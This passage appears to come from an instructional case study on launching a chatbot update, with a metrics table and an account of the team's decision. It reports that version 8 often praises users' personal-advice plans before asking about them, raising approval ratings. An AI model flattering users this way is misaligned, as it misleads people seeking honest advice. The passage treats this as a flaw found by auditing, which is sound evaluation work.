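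| **Guardrail:** rating of personal advice two weeks later, out of 5 | 3.90 | 3.80 | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.02) | At most −0.20 | Unclear |
| **Monitoring:** positivity rate | 71% | 76% | +5 points | None | Audit |
| **Monitoring:** messages per conversation | 5.1 | 5.6 | +10% | None | Audit |

In the audit, positivity rose from 68% to 78% for personal advice, which received half of the clicks, and stayed at 74% for everything else. Readers who don't know which version they are reading notice that version 8 often praises a plan before asking about it. The extra messages also come mostly from personal advice, so better spreadsheet help doesn't explain them.

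The team doesn't launch version 8. It keeps the spreadsheet training, removes the examples that taught the warmer tone and runs all the tests again. It also collects 2,400 delayed ratings per version instead of 600, which halves the margin of error. If the delayed rating is again 0.10 lower, the interval will run from about −0.16 to −0.04, and the revised version will pass that guardrail. The head of product wants to release version 8 anyway because of its thumbs ratings. Under the company's rules, she would have to put her reasons in writing, and a reviewer outside her team would have to agree.
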